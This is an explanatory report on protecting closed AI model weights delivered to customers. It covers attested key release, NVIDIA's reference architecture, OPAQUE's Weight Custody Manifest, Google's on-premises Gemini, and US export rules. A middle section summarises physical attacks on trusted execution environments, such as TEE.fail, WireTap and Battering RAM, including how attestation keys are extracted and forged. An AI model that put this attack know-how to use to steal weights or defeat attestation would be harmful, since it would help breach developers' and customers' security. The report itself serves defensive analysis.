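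A large training run would probably lose more than this, because it uses many servers. Asad and Grunseid tested only one, and report that confidential mode blocks the direct network connection GPUs in different servers normally use to exchange data.

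## Proprietary weights on a customer's own machines

Some customers want to run a developer's closed model on their own hardware, often because law or company policy requires their data to stay on their premises. The developer then has to give the weight file to an organisation that controls the disks, the servers and the building. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model providers.

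The developer could avoid that risk by offering the model only over the internet, but then the customer would have to send its data out. NVIDIA's alternative is to give the customer the encrypted weights and release the key only to an attested environment, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. Unlike in that design, the developer doesn't own or rent the machines, and the people who run them work for the customer.

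### Who supplies the weights, the machine and the key

NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for this arrangement, a template for other companies to build from, which it last updated in June 2026. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, meaning a virtual machine inside a TEE. A deployment goes as follows:

1. The model provider prepares an image, which is a file containing the virtual machine's operating system and inference software. It sends the image to the customer's site along with the encrypted weights.
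2. The platform operator, who may be the customer's own IT department, starts the image on approved hardware.
3. The virtual machine obtains the model key from the key-release service through an attested exchange. The attestation covers the processor, the GPU and the software.

According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, every component that can access plaintext weights must be inside the attested environment. That includes the whole inference server, so the provider has much more code to secure than with a small loader. The version NVIDIA tested uses an image with remote login disabled.

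The measurements also cover how the operator starts the machine. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the service must withhold the key if the operator changes the virtual firmware, the disk image or the number of virtual processors. After a routine firmware or driver update on the customer's own server, someone has to approve new measurements before the service will release the production key needed to run the model.

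In NVIDIA's design, the model's owner chooses the approved measurements, and a key-release authority stores and enforces them. The owner and the authority can be the same organisation. In NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, which covers a version of the design for containers (packaged programs), the model provider runs the key-release service or hires someone else to run it.

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a working version with Fortanix, a company that sells key management. Fortanix's software checks the attestations and releases the keys, while the model provider controls the key policy. Fortanix offers its products as an online service or for installation on site, and the parties choose one for each deployment. If the software runs in the customer's building, the model provider needs to know who can administer it.

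In the container version, the customer could have some control over the approved measurements. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the measurements that the service will accept. If the customer is the operator, it submits some of the measurements used to determine which environments receive the key. Unless the provider reviews each entry before it takes effect, the customer could register its own image that copies the weights.

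### What NVIDIA trusts each party with

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* contains a table of what the design relies on each party to do and what it keeps from them. In simpler wording, it reads:

| Party | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defining the approved software and protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner (the customer) | Deciding what data may enter the service and what it may log or keep | Plaintext weights, model keys or the model's internals |
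| Platform operator | Launching the service correctly and keeping it available | Plaintext weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Confidential-computing software provider | Correct software, measurements, updates and enforcement of key release | Production model keys, unless it runs a trusted key-release service |
| Application developer | The application's behaviour, permissions and logging | Model keys or plaintext weights |
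| Key-release authority | Enforcing the policy correctly and keeping audit records | Administering the host or the virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Sending authorised inputs | The model's internals or administrative control |

NVIDIA bars the key-release authority only from administering the machines. It keeps the weights, the keys or the model's internals from every other party except the model provider, with an exception for a software provider that runs the key service. The authority could hardly do its job without control over the keys, so the restrictions on the other parties depend on its honesty and the security of its systems.

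NVIDIA acknowledges this by listing "a compromised attestation or key-release administrator" among the threats the design does not stop. Such an administrator could approve an image that leaks the weights, just as a policy editor at the invented company could approve a loader that leaks them.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the architecture says that the provider "retains exclusive control of model weights" on the customer's premises. This claim is too strong, because the customer can freely copy the encrypted file. The provider has exclusive control over the plaintext only if it runs the key service or can trust whoever does.

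Keeping control of the keys away from the customer's machines still prevents either side's administrators from reading the weights without the other's help. A key administrator with no login at the customer's site cannot fetch the encrypted file from there. The customer's administrators can fetch it but cannot change the key policy.

The design also does not protect against flaws in the inference software, side channels (clues such as timing that reveal what a program is processing) or physical attacks. All three are more serious when a potential thief owns the machine. The customer can test the inference server on its own premises for as long as it likes, and controls the network over which stolen weights would leave.

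The customer also takes a risk by running the model provider's software, which could leak the customer's data. NVIDIA suggests that the parties agree on signed files, permitted network connections and logging rules, with source-code reviews or outside audits where the stakes are higher.

NVIDIA calls the architecture "proven" for frontier models. It describes a validation with Fortanix that used servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and about 760 gigabytes of GPU memory each. One such server could not hold a model whose weights take up terabytes. The architecture also supports other GPUs, including the H200 and B200.

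### The Weight Custody Manifest

NVIDIA's architecture leaves the companies to agree on their own release policy. In September 2026, OPAQUE published a proposed standard format for that policy, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that "WCM protects the model from the customer." OPAQUE sells confidential-computing systems, so it stands to gain if developers adopt the format.

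Siddique explained the format in more detail in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published by an industry group for AI agent software. A manifest is a file that accompanies the encrypted weights and contains:

- an identifier for the exact weights it covers
- the measurements of the approved inference software
- the attestation evidence that the hardware must provide
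- signatures from the builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key-release service

A manifest can also link to a separate signature that shows where the weights came from.

Neither the builder nor the custodian can issue a valid manifest alone. This resembles the second approval that would remove a policy editor from the rule 3 count, but it applies only to the manifest itself. The custodian's key broker, the program that releases the key, has its own setting for which manifest to trust, and Siddique notes that valid signatures alone do not give a manifest authority. Someone who controls the broker may therefore be able to change that setting, or replace the broker's software, without the builder's signature.

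The key exchange works much as it does in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, with a temporary key pair for each launch. WCM also requires the broker to send the program in the TEE a challenge, which is a new value that the broker will accept only once. The attestation must include that value, along with GPU evidence if the manifest requires it. Before releasing the key, the broker checks whether anyone has withdrawn approval.

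The challenge prevents someone from reusing an old attestation. Without it, a customer could record an attestation while its server was in an approved state, change the server and present the recording later. The broker would then decide based on outdated evidence, even if the customer could not open the reply. NVIDIA's design uses a one-time value for the same reason.

### What the 91 tests check

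OPAQUE supplies 91 tests with the format. They check the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, the rules that apply while a model runs, and the records of models derived from the original. Help Net Security reports that the tests fall into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10.

OPAQUE's own software passed all 91 tests, which Siddique describes as a self-test rather than independent certification. The tests use synthetic certificates instead of a chip manufacturer's, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. For large language models, this leaves out the GPU, which holds the plaintext weights most of the time.

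Siddique ran a simple demonstration that has the same limits. It used one approved measurement and one changed measurement. The broker released the key for the approved measurement and withheld it for the changed one, which was not on the list. The key was a placeholder, the attestations were synthetic and the program loaded no weights. The demonstration shows that the software compares measurements correctly, which is necessary but the easiest part to get right.

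OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. That is better evidence than the tests, but it comes from the company promoting the format. A developer would still need to test the hardware at each customer's site. Even then, Help Net Security points out that the broker cannot tell whether a valid signature comes from genuine hardware or from someone who has physically extracted its signing key.

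### Withdrawing a key from a running model

A developer may want to withdraw a model when a contract ends or when it suspects the customer of trying to steal the weights. In NVIDIA's architecture, the developer can do this by disabling the key. The next time the virtual machine starts, it cannot decrypt the weights, so the service does not run.

A machine that is already running does not need to request the key again. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the attestation exchange as "typically a one-time startup event". A customer who expects to lose permission could therefore keep the model running by not restarting the server. The Fortanix version sends regular attestation signals, called heartbeats, but NVIDIA lists them as something for operators to monitor, not as a trigger for erasing the key.

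WCM tries to close this gap by making permission expire. The program in the TEE has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. The customer cannot simply remove this rule, because the altered program would have a different measurement and would not receive the key at its next launch.

The renewal interval determines how quickly the developer can cut off a customer. With hourly renewal, a customer could keep using the model for up to an hour after the developer withdrew permission. But a network failure of more than an hour would shut down the service even for a customer that had done nothing wrong.

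Expiry also depends on the program having the correct time. Siddique says deployers must provide a suitable time source. If the program relied on the host's clock, an administrator could set the clock back and postpone the expiry.

A loaded model runs on plaintext weights and can keep running after the key is erased, so the program also has to clear the weights from main memory and the GPU. Siddique warns that a status change in a Python program does not prove the machine has overwritten the key in memory. The same caution applies to the weights, which are far larger and may exist in several copies.

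After a developer successfully withdraws a customer's access, the customer still has the encrypted file. The developer can destroy the keys to that file, as it could after a theft, but this is practical only if each customer's copy has its own data key and wrapping key. If ten customers shared the same keys, destroying them to exclude one would stop the other nine from restarting their servers.

### Gemini on customers' own servers

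Google offers one of its closed models on customers' hardware through a service called Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API. The service supports Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that was not Google's most capable even then. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains the hardware, while Google supplies, installs and manages the software.

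To run Gemini on its own machines, a customer needs a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in a configuration that Google has certified. A Google technician installs the software on site. The model runs in confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says these machines and Intel's attestation service protect the weights and prompts while they are in use.

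Google Cloud also requires a constant internet connection, over which the customer's installation sends Google a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. A customer therefore can't keep the model running indefinitely by disconnecting the server, which might be possible in a system that attests only at startup.

Google's description of the service leaves out who holds the key to the weights, who can change the approved measurements, whether a restart requires a new key release and what shuts the virtual machines down. A shutdown controlled from inside the TEE would be harder for a customer to block than one controlled by software on the host. Google's statements show that it limits how long the model can run without contact, but an outsider cannot tell from them how many people could decrypt the weights.

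An air-gapped installation has no outside connection, so a heartbeat is impossible. SC Media reported that Google also offered Gemini for air-gapped installations, and that early adopters of its on-premises service included several Singaporean government agencies. A developer that wanted attested key release at such a site would have to run the key service on hardware in the customer's building, or have someone bring in each new permission by hand.

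Other companies use the same technology but describe it in less detail. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Dell and SpaceXAI use it to protect proprietary weights on premises. The term "confidential computing" alone does not show that a service protects weights, because some services use the technology mainly to hide customers' data from the provider. Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, explains why Cohere's staff cannot read prompts sent to its encrypted service, but does not discuss who holds the keys to the weights.

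### Who has access after delivery

Suppose the invented company delivers its model to a bank. It encrypts the bank's copy under separate keys, and the same 10 people (6 policy editors and 4 organisation administrators) control the release of those keys. The policy names one exact measurement. All 25 people who administer the bank's storage and servers can copy the encrypted file.

This table counts people at both organisations:

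| Situation | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery to the bank | 400 | 0 | 10 |
| After delivery, while the bank's TEE works as intended | 425 | 0 | 10 |
| After delivery, if 5 of the bank's 25 also administer its key service | 425 | 0 | 15 |
| After delivery, if all 25 can defeat the bank's TEE | 425 | 0 | 35 |

The bank's 25 administrators have access under rule 1 as soon as the file arrives, but not under rule 3 as long as the TEE works, because they cannot get the file decrypted or read the plaintext in memory. The company's 10 key administrators still count as having access after delivery.

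If the key service is installed at the bank and 5 of the bank's administrators can change the approved measurements, those 5 also have access to the weights. This is because they have the encrypted file and can get it decrypted, even if the bank's contract forbids it.

The company could instead hire an outside firm to release the bank's keys. If 4 of that firm's employees could change the policy but had no access to the file, none of them would count alone under rule 3. Any of the 4 could still work with any of the bank's 25 administrators, so 100 different pairs of people could decrypt the weights. The company would have no authority over either organisation's staff, so it would have to rely on contracts and audits to prevent this.

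## TEE.fail and other physical attacks on attestation

The rule 3 count excludes the bank's 25 administrators only while the bank's TEE works. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to defeat the TEEs in current servers. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a customer running a model on its own premises already has.

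### The signing key behind an attestation

A key service checks only the attestation, A = Sign(h, m, p), and never inspects the loader or the machine itself. The attestation is a signature over the loader's measurement m and public key p, made with the hardware's key h. The exchange is secure only if genuine hardware alone can use h.

A thief who extracts h can produce A′ = Sign(h, m, p′) without running the loader, where m is the approved measurement and p′ is the thief's own public key. The signature is valid and the measurement is approved, so the key service returns Encrypt(p′, d), which the thief decrypts to get the data key d. The service can't reject p′ for being unfamiliar, because a real loader generates a new public key every time it starts. A one-time challenge doesn't prevent the attack either, because the thief can sign the new value too.

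Anyone with the loader's program file can compute the measurement, so it is not secret. The thief still needs the encrypted files and a connection to the key service, but the bank's administrators already have both.

The chip's manufacturer could also forge attestations. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), a proposal from the Japanese company Acompany, notes that the manufacturer knows either the signing key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A developer therefore also depends on the manufacturer's staff and cannot count how many of them could use those secrets.

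### What TEE.fail extracted

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing between them. Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and those repetitions can reveal a key while a program is using it.

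The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts with hobbyist tools. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack also required control of the server's operating system, so a technician who could open the case but had no administrator login could not have repeated it in the same way. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

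The researchers tested Intel's SGX, which protects single programs, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

| Protection | What the researchers obtained | What they could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | The key that vouches for a machine's attestation keys | Sign any attestation without using a TEE |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Signing keys from encryption software inside a protected virtual machine | Use secrets that the virtual machine should have kept private |
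| NVIDIA Confidential Computing | A genuine attestation from a different computer | Pass NVIDIA's check while running programs without protection |

The Intel machine had the status "UpToDate", the highest level of trust in Intel's system, so installing every available update would not have prevented the attack. Chuang and colleagues describe taking AMD keys only from software inside the virtual machine, but Unmitigated Risk, a website with a timeline of TEE failures, lists attestation keys from both Intel and AMD as extracted.

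TEE.fail forged the processor's attestation and presented another computer's GPU attestation as the attacker's own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. The attack worked against two applications built with dstack, Phala's tool for running packaged programs in TDX. One was an interface for a language model.

Requiring GPU evidence does little to protect weights if the key service can't verify that the GPU and the processor are in the same machine. A thief could forge the processor's attestation, submit genuine evidence from a GPU elsewhere and receive the data key on an unprotected computer.

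Protecting the attestation key alone would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key directly from a program inside SGX, which gave them the master key of a blockchain called Secret. A model loader also holds a private key, and anyone who obtained it could decrypt the key service's reply. The researchers did not report trying this on a loader or stealing any weights.

Weights are harder to recognise in encrypted memory than a key in use. Intel (2026) explains that its processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks and that an observer can build a dictionary for each block, which works best when the data takes few different values. One block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list, so a thief would do better to go after a key. Other methods of extracting weights may exist, since Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes HyperTheft,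 a 2024 attack that extracted them by observing encrypted memory.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and a software attack

Two other interposer attacks became public shortly before TEE.fail. The Georgia Tech and Purdue team had built WireTap, which also cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. KU Leuven developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham for under 50 euros.

| Attack (2025) | Type of memory | Protections affected | What the interposer did | Result |
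|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Recorded encrypted data | Attestation key within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Redirected memory addresses | Read and write access to SGX memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Recorded encrypted data | Intel attestation key; secrets from an AMD virtual machine |

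Battering RAM is cheaper than the other two attacks, but it changes what the processor reads, while they only observe memory traffic. A processor that checks its memory for tampering can therefore catch some of Battering RAM's redirections and still leak data to a passive observer.

When WireTap appeared on 30 September, a developer could have avoided it by buying servers with the newer DDR5 memory. TEE.fail, which appeared four weeks later, also works against DDR5 servers. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

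*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The chip derives its attestation keys from that secret. The researchers combined a flaw in the firmware of the chip's security processor with weak access controls on the component that stores the secret. Guards and locked cabinets would not stop this attack, so the operators of a key service that still accepts Milan machines have to consider the people who control the machines' software as well as those with physical access.

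### Attacks outside the manufacturers' threat models

Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that such attacks are out of scope. After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel had said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It cited a 2021 publication that stated the limits of its memory encryption, and told customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix for TEE.fail. NVIDIA's reference architecture for systems on customers' premises also treats physical attacks as out of scope.

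*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, defends the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model, which it says the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute". The design relies on whoever hosts the hardware not to attack it physically.

A manufacturer that never promised protection against an interposer has not broken a promise when one works. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid having to trust the operator. Relying on the building's physical security is reasonable only if the owner of the secrets can trust the people who control the building.

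### A guarded data centre

If a developer runs its model in its own data centre, an attacker would have to get past the guards, attach equipment to a working server and control its operating system, all without anyone noticing. The Ritual employee's post describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security, and calls a hardware attack "loud" because it involves so many steps and people. The manufacturers' answer is convincing in this setting. The main remaining risk is an employee with a legitimate reason to open servers, and the developer can reduce it by never letting anyone open one alone.

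However, a guarded building protects only the machines inside it. An attacker can buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at home and use that key to sign the approved measurement. If the key-release policy accepts any genuine Intel machine, the developer's guards do not prevent this attack. Sakurai attributes the problem to the fact that attestation shows what code is running but not which organisation manages the machine.

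Renting from a large cloud provider does not necessarily solve this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the three biggest:

- Google Cloud's ordinary TDX attestation has no Google signature, so the same firmware running in a basement would produce evidence that looks the same. Google was reportedly working on a link between the two.
- Azure adds a certificate showing that the machine is in Azure.
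- AWS signs attestations for Nitro Enclaves itself, so nobody else can issue one. The post warns that Nitro gives no protection against an AWS insider with physical access.

A developer that relies on a provider's signature has to trust the provider's staff and guards, but it no longer has to worry about physical attacks on servers of the same type elsewhere.

### A server the customer owns

At the bank, the guards work for the customer, the organisation that the developer wants to keep from reading the weights. Relying on the building's security therefore means trusting the customer, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary.

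The customer can also practise on a spare server, try again after a failure and choose when to attack. The equipment costs almost nothing compared with training a leading model. Expiring permissions do not protect the file from someone with the data key, who can decrypt it on another machine where nothing enforces the expiry.

The developer's remaining protections are mostly outside the technology. It can inspect the site, seal the servers and write penalties into the contract. A regulated bank probably has more to lose from being caught than it could gain from a copy of the model. A company that wants to build a competing product may decide the copy is worth the risk, and a government may not fear a lawsuit. A developer that cannot accept the loss of its weights should not deliver them to customers like these, however well the key exchange works.

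### Binding keys to known machines

A developer can configure the key service to accept only machines on a list. Each processor has a unique identifier, and the manufacturer's certificates connect the attestation key to it. A key extracted from a second-hand server therefore fails the check if that server's processor is not on the developer's list.

TEE Anchor does this with certificates. The organisation that manages a machine signs its identifier, and whoever checks the attestation compares it with the certificate. In Sakurai's tests the check added about 5 milliseconds, too little to justify leaving it out. The tool is a prototype, and its results for Arm's TEE come from an emulator because the hardware was not yet available.

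Intel is developing a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Intel's tool makes the statement valid for five years by default. If the owner sold a server after one year, the statement could remain valid for four more, so the paper recommends shorter periods.

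Both systems require trusting whoever signs the certificate. Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, so TEE Anchor gives no protection against the organisation itself. If the bank certified its own servers, the developer would learn only that they belonged to the bank.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, tries to verify a machine's location without relying only on its owner. According to Sakurai, its members see the machine in person, use tamper-evident radio tags and vote on additions to a shared registry. This gives stronger assurance than a certificate from the owner, but the checks cost much more, and someone can still attack the machine after the members leave.

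### Revoking an extracted key

A developer that learns someone has extracted a key can remove the machine from its list. Sakurai expects this to be faster than reporting the problem to the manufacturer and waiting for it to revoke the key. On Intel machines, a factory reset also creates a new identity, so endorsements of the old one no longer match.

Such an attack is hard to detect because a passive interposer changes nothing in memory, and a forged request looks like an ordinary model start in the key service's log. The only sign may be that the developer released a key more often than its servers started, which is a good reason to compare the two records.

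Revocation also comes too late if the service has already released the data key, because the thief can keep using that key to decrypt the copied file, as happened at LastPass.

### Memory encryption and tamper protection

A lasting fix would be memory encryption that produces different ciphertext each time, even for the same data. Intel's older SGX for personal computers worked this way and also detected replay, in which an attacker puts an earlier ciphertext back into memory. It supported up to 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte, which a large model needs. Intel gave up the stronger protection to support the larger memory, and Chuang and colleagues report that the company cannot restore it with an update to existing processors.

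Some newer Xeon processors have an integrity mode that detects certain changes to memory, and Intel says it adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But in its 2026 summary, Intel rates protection against physical replay as "No" with or without this mode, and confidentiality as "Partial". Programs can add random values to sensitive data to make patterns harder to recognise, but this uses more memory.

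Unlike an HSM, a server is not a sealed device, and a technician can reach its memory slots. Tamper seals and sensors on the case could reveal an interposer, provided someone other than the attacker checks them.

| Remedy | Availability in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Key policy that lists individual servers | In use on AWS for Nitro Enclaves | Needs an update for every replacement server |
| AMD signing key specific to a cloud provider | In AMD's products | For cloud providers, not developers or their customers |
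| Intel ownership endorsements | First tools released; file format still a draft | Covers only Intel machines |
| TEE Anchor | Public prototype | Depends on the organisation's physical security |
| Intel memory integrity mode | In fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors | Does not stop passive observation or physical replay |
| Server memory encryption that detects physical replay | Not in Intel's current server processors | Needs new hardware |

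Intel's tools are at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, the moderator Benny_Intel announced a first version that extracts machines' identities, the step before signing endorsements.

### Counting people who can reach a machine

Physical attacks add people only to the count under rule 3. Rules 1 and 2 still give 425 and 0 at the invented company and its bank, because a physical attack doesn't change anyone's permissions.

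Suppose that 6 of the bank's 25 administrators can also open its servers and have the equipment and skill for an attack like TEE.fail. The bank's servers use Intel processors, and the developer's key service accepts requests from the bank's network. The table shows the rule 3 total in separate situations, including the developer's own 10 key administrators each time:

| Situation | Policy accepts any genuine machine | Policy names the bank's machines |
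|---|---|---|
| Nobody can defeat the TEE or has an extracted key | 10 | 10 |
| 6 bank administrators can attack the bank's servers | 16 | 16 |
| All 25 have a key extracted from a server elsewhere | 35 | 10 |
| All 25 have a key extracted from one of the bank's servers | 35 | 35 |

Naming machines helps most in the third situation, where it keeps the total at 10 instead of 35. It doesn't help in the second, because the 6 administrators are attacking a machine the developer has approved. In the fourth, one person's attack is enough to give all 25 access, because a copied key works from any computer.

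Rule 3 excludes an administrator who would first have to buy a server and learn the attack, but this is little obstacle when the server is on sale and the equipment is cheap. The count also leaves out pairs who would have to work together, such as an administrator without access to the server room and a technician who can open the machine but cannot log in to it.

If the encrypted file leaks beyond the bank, the count also includes outsiders who have an accepted key and can connect to the key service. The developer can limit this by requiring separate login credentials for every request. It can also remove a compromised server from the policy, which would bring the 35 in the bottom right of the table back to 10, as long as none of the 25 had already used the extracted key to get the data key.

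## What export, payment, health and data-protection rules say about encrypted data

If the bank in the previous section were outside the United States, an American developer would also have to consider whether sending it the encrypted file counts as an export. US export rules address this question directly and distinguish holding ciphertext from being able to read it. Rules on payment cards, health records, defence information and personal data also cover encrypted files, but treat them differently because the rules have different purposes.

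### The export exception for encrypted files

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and "technology", roughly meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a product. Under the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which the rules call a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee.

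On those definitions alone, a company that copied a file to its own server in Frankfurt would be exporting it. Section 734.18 makes an exception for encrypted technology and software that meet these conditions:

- The information is unclassified.
- It is encrypted end to end. It must stay encrypted all the way from the sender's security boundary, in the sender's country, to the recipient's boundary in theirs. The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so a company can use the exception to store its own files abroad.
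- Nobody has given the means of decryption to a third party. This is part of the definition of end-to-end encryption.
- The cryptography complies with FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption hardware and software, or with its successors. The company must also manage its keys in line with official guidance. Other methods qualify if they are at least as effective.
- The company does not intentionally store the file in a country from Country Group D:5. These are countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data passing through such a country over the internet does not count as stored there.

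Under section 734.18(c), the ability to access technology or software in this encrypted form "does not constitute the release or export" of it. Rule 1, which counts everyone who can read the stored file, therefore does not apply for export purposes. So a storage operator in Frankfurt who can download qualifying ciphertext has not received the technology inside it.

The conditions are the same in the April 2026 text and in a January 2025 copy, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*. A November 2026 rule amended other provisions in the same part of the regulations, so a company that relies on the exception should check the current wording.

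### Releasing the contents and handing over the key

Two other sections apply when someone gets past the encryption. One of them, section 734.15, defines a release as revealing technology or source code to a foreign person through inspection, or exchanging it with one orally or in writing. Anyone who causes a release, to themselves or someone else, needs the same authorisation as for an export to that person.

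Section 734.19 covers "access information", which includes decryption keys, network access codes and passwords. Sending a key requires authorisation if sending the technology itself would, provided the sender knows that sending the key would result in an unauthorised release.

The table applies these sections to weights that a company would need a licence to share with a particular foreign colleague. It assumes that the weights count as technology, which is uncertain.

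| Event | Section | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague can download qualifying ciphertext | 734.18(c) | No release or export |
| The colleague inspects the decrypted weights | 734.15(a) | Release |
| An administrator grants the colleague the decrypt right, and the colleague reads the weights | 734.15(b) | The administrator needed authorisation |
| The colleague edits the key policy, decrypts the file and reads it | 734.15(b) | The colleague needed authorisation |
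| An employee emails the colleague the data key, knowing that the colleague will use it to read the weights | 734.19(a) | The employee needed authorisation |

The three counting rules measure what people could do, so none exactly matches the EAR's approach of regulating what they actually do. At the invented company, the 6 policy editors count under rule 3 even if they never change the policy. An editor who is a foreign national and doesn't change the policy has not received a release, but one who grants themselves the decrypt right and reads the weights has caused one. A company that wants to prevent such releases still needs the rule 3 list because it shows who could cause one without help.

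A company can comply with the export rules and still lose its weights. Because of the knowledge requirement, section 734.19(a) does not apply to a developer if an intruder steals its key. The exception also does not require a company to replace a key after someone steals the ciphertext, a precaution that LastPass failed to take.

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, have a similar exception but treat keys more strictly. A side-by-side text from JD Supra, a legal publishing site, shows two differences:

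- Under the ITAR, giving a foreign person a key requires authorisation if the key "can cause or enable" access to the unencrypted data. The sender does not have to know that anyone will use it. This is closer to rule 3, because it looks at what the recipient could do.
- Using a key to put data into unencrypted form outside the United States is itself a release. The definition does not require a foreign person to see the data.

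The EAR's definition of release has no equivalent of the second provision. This matters for model weights because a program can decrypt them on a foreign server without anyone looking at them.

### Weights stored abroad

Suppose a developer encrypts its weights and keeps the only keys in its own HSM in the United States, then uploads the encrypted file to a cloud provider's storage in Germany. This fits the exception well because the file leaves the developer's security boundary as ciphertext, the developer is both sender and recipient, and the provider cannot decrypt it. If the cryptography qualifies, storing the file in Germany is not an export.

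It is less clear whether the exception applies when the provider's key service holds the wrapping key. The exception does not apply if the developer has given "the means of decryption" to any third party, and section 734.18 does not specify whether using a cloud key service counts as doing so.

A developer could argue that it doesn't, because the wrapping key stays inside the provider's HSM, the provider's employees never receive a copy, and the developer sets the policy for who can use the key.

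The opposing argument is that the provider runs the decryption service and could bypass the policy, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic pointed out. If "means of decryption" includes a working system that decrypts on request, the provider has it. The text also refers to "any third party", not just foreign companies, so choosing an American provider does not resolve the question. Moving the key to a second cloud company does not resolve it either, because that company would also be a third party.

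The second reading seems safer for a developer, because the exception depends on nobody else being able to decrypt, and a party that promises not to decrypt may still be able to. A developer that needs certainty can hold the key in its own hardware or ask the bureau for an opinion.

Where the decryption takes place can also rule out the exception:

| Arrangement for a file stored abroad | Does the exception apply? |
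|---|---|
| Encrypted before upload, keys only with the developer | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| Encrypted before upload, wrapping key in the provider's key service | Unsettled |
| The provider's storage service encrypts and decrypts the file abroad | Probably not, because the service handles plaintext outside the developer's boundary |
| The same, with the wrapping key in the developer's own key manager | Probably not, for the same reason |
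| The developer sends the key to a TEE abroad, which decrypts the weights | Stored file: yes, until the key goes abroad. Running model: unsettled |

In the fourth arrangement, the storage service decrypts the weights before they reach the developer, even with an external key store.

In the last arrangement, the developer could argue that its TEE is the intended recipient and that no foreign person has inspected the weights. But plaintext weights exist on a foreign machine, and if the customer owns that machine, an attack like TEE.fail could reveal them. A cautious developer would treat this deployment as an export and check whether it needs a licence.

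Section 734.19(b) raises another difficulty for deliveries to customers because it classifies a "software key", meaning a licence key that lets someone use a program, the same way as the program. If weights count as software, a key that lets a customer run a model might fall under this provision, which has no knowledge requirement. The provision seems to be written for ordinary software licences and does not mention encrypted weights.

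The exception matters less for employees inside the United States. Ciphertext reveals nothing to a person who inspects it, so under section 734.15 the invented company would not be releasing anything to the 374 people who have only permission to read the storage. This would hold even if the company's use of AWS KMS ruled out the exception.

### The 2025 control on model weights

If a transfer does not qualify for the exception, it may be an export, and the company must then check whether the item requires a licence for that destination and recipient. For most of the history of AI, the US control list had no specific entry for model weights.

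The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the export control list under classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights, if they were trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Exporting these weights to any country would require a licence unless an exception applied.

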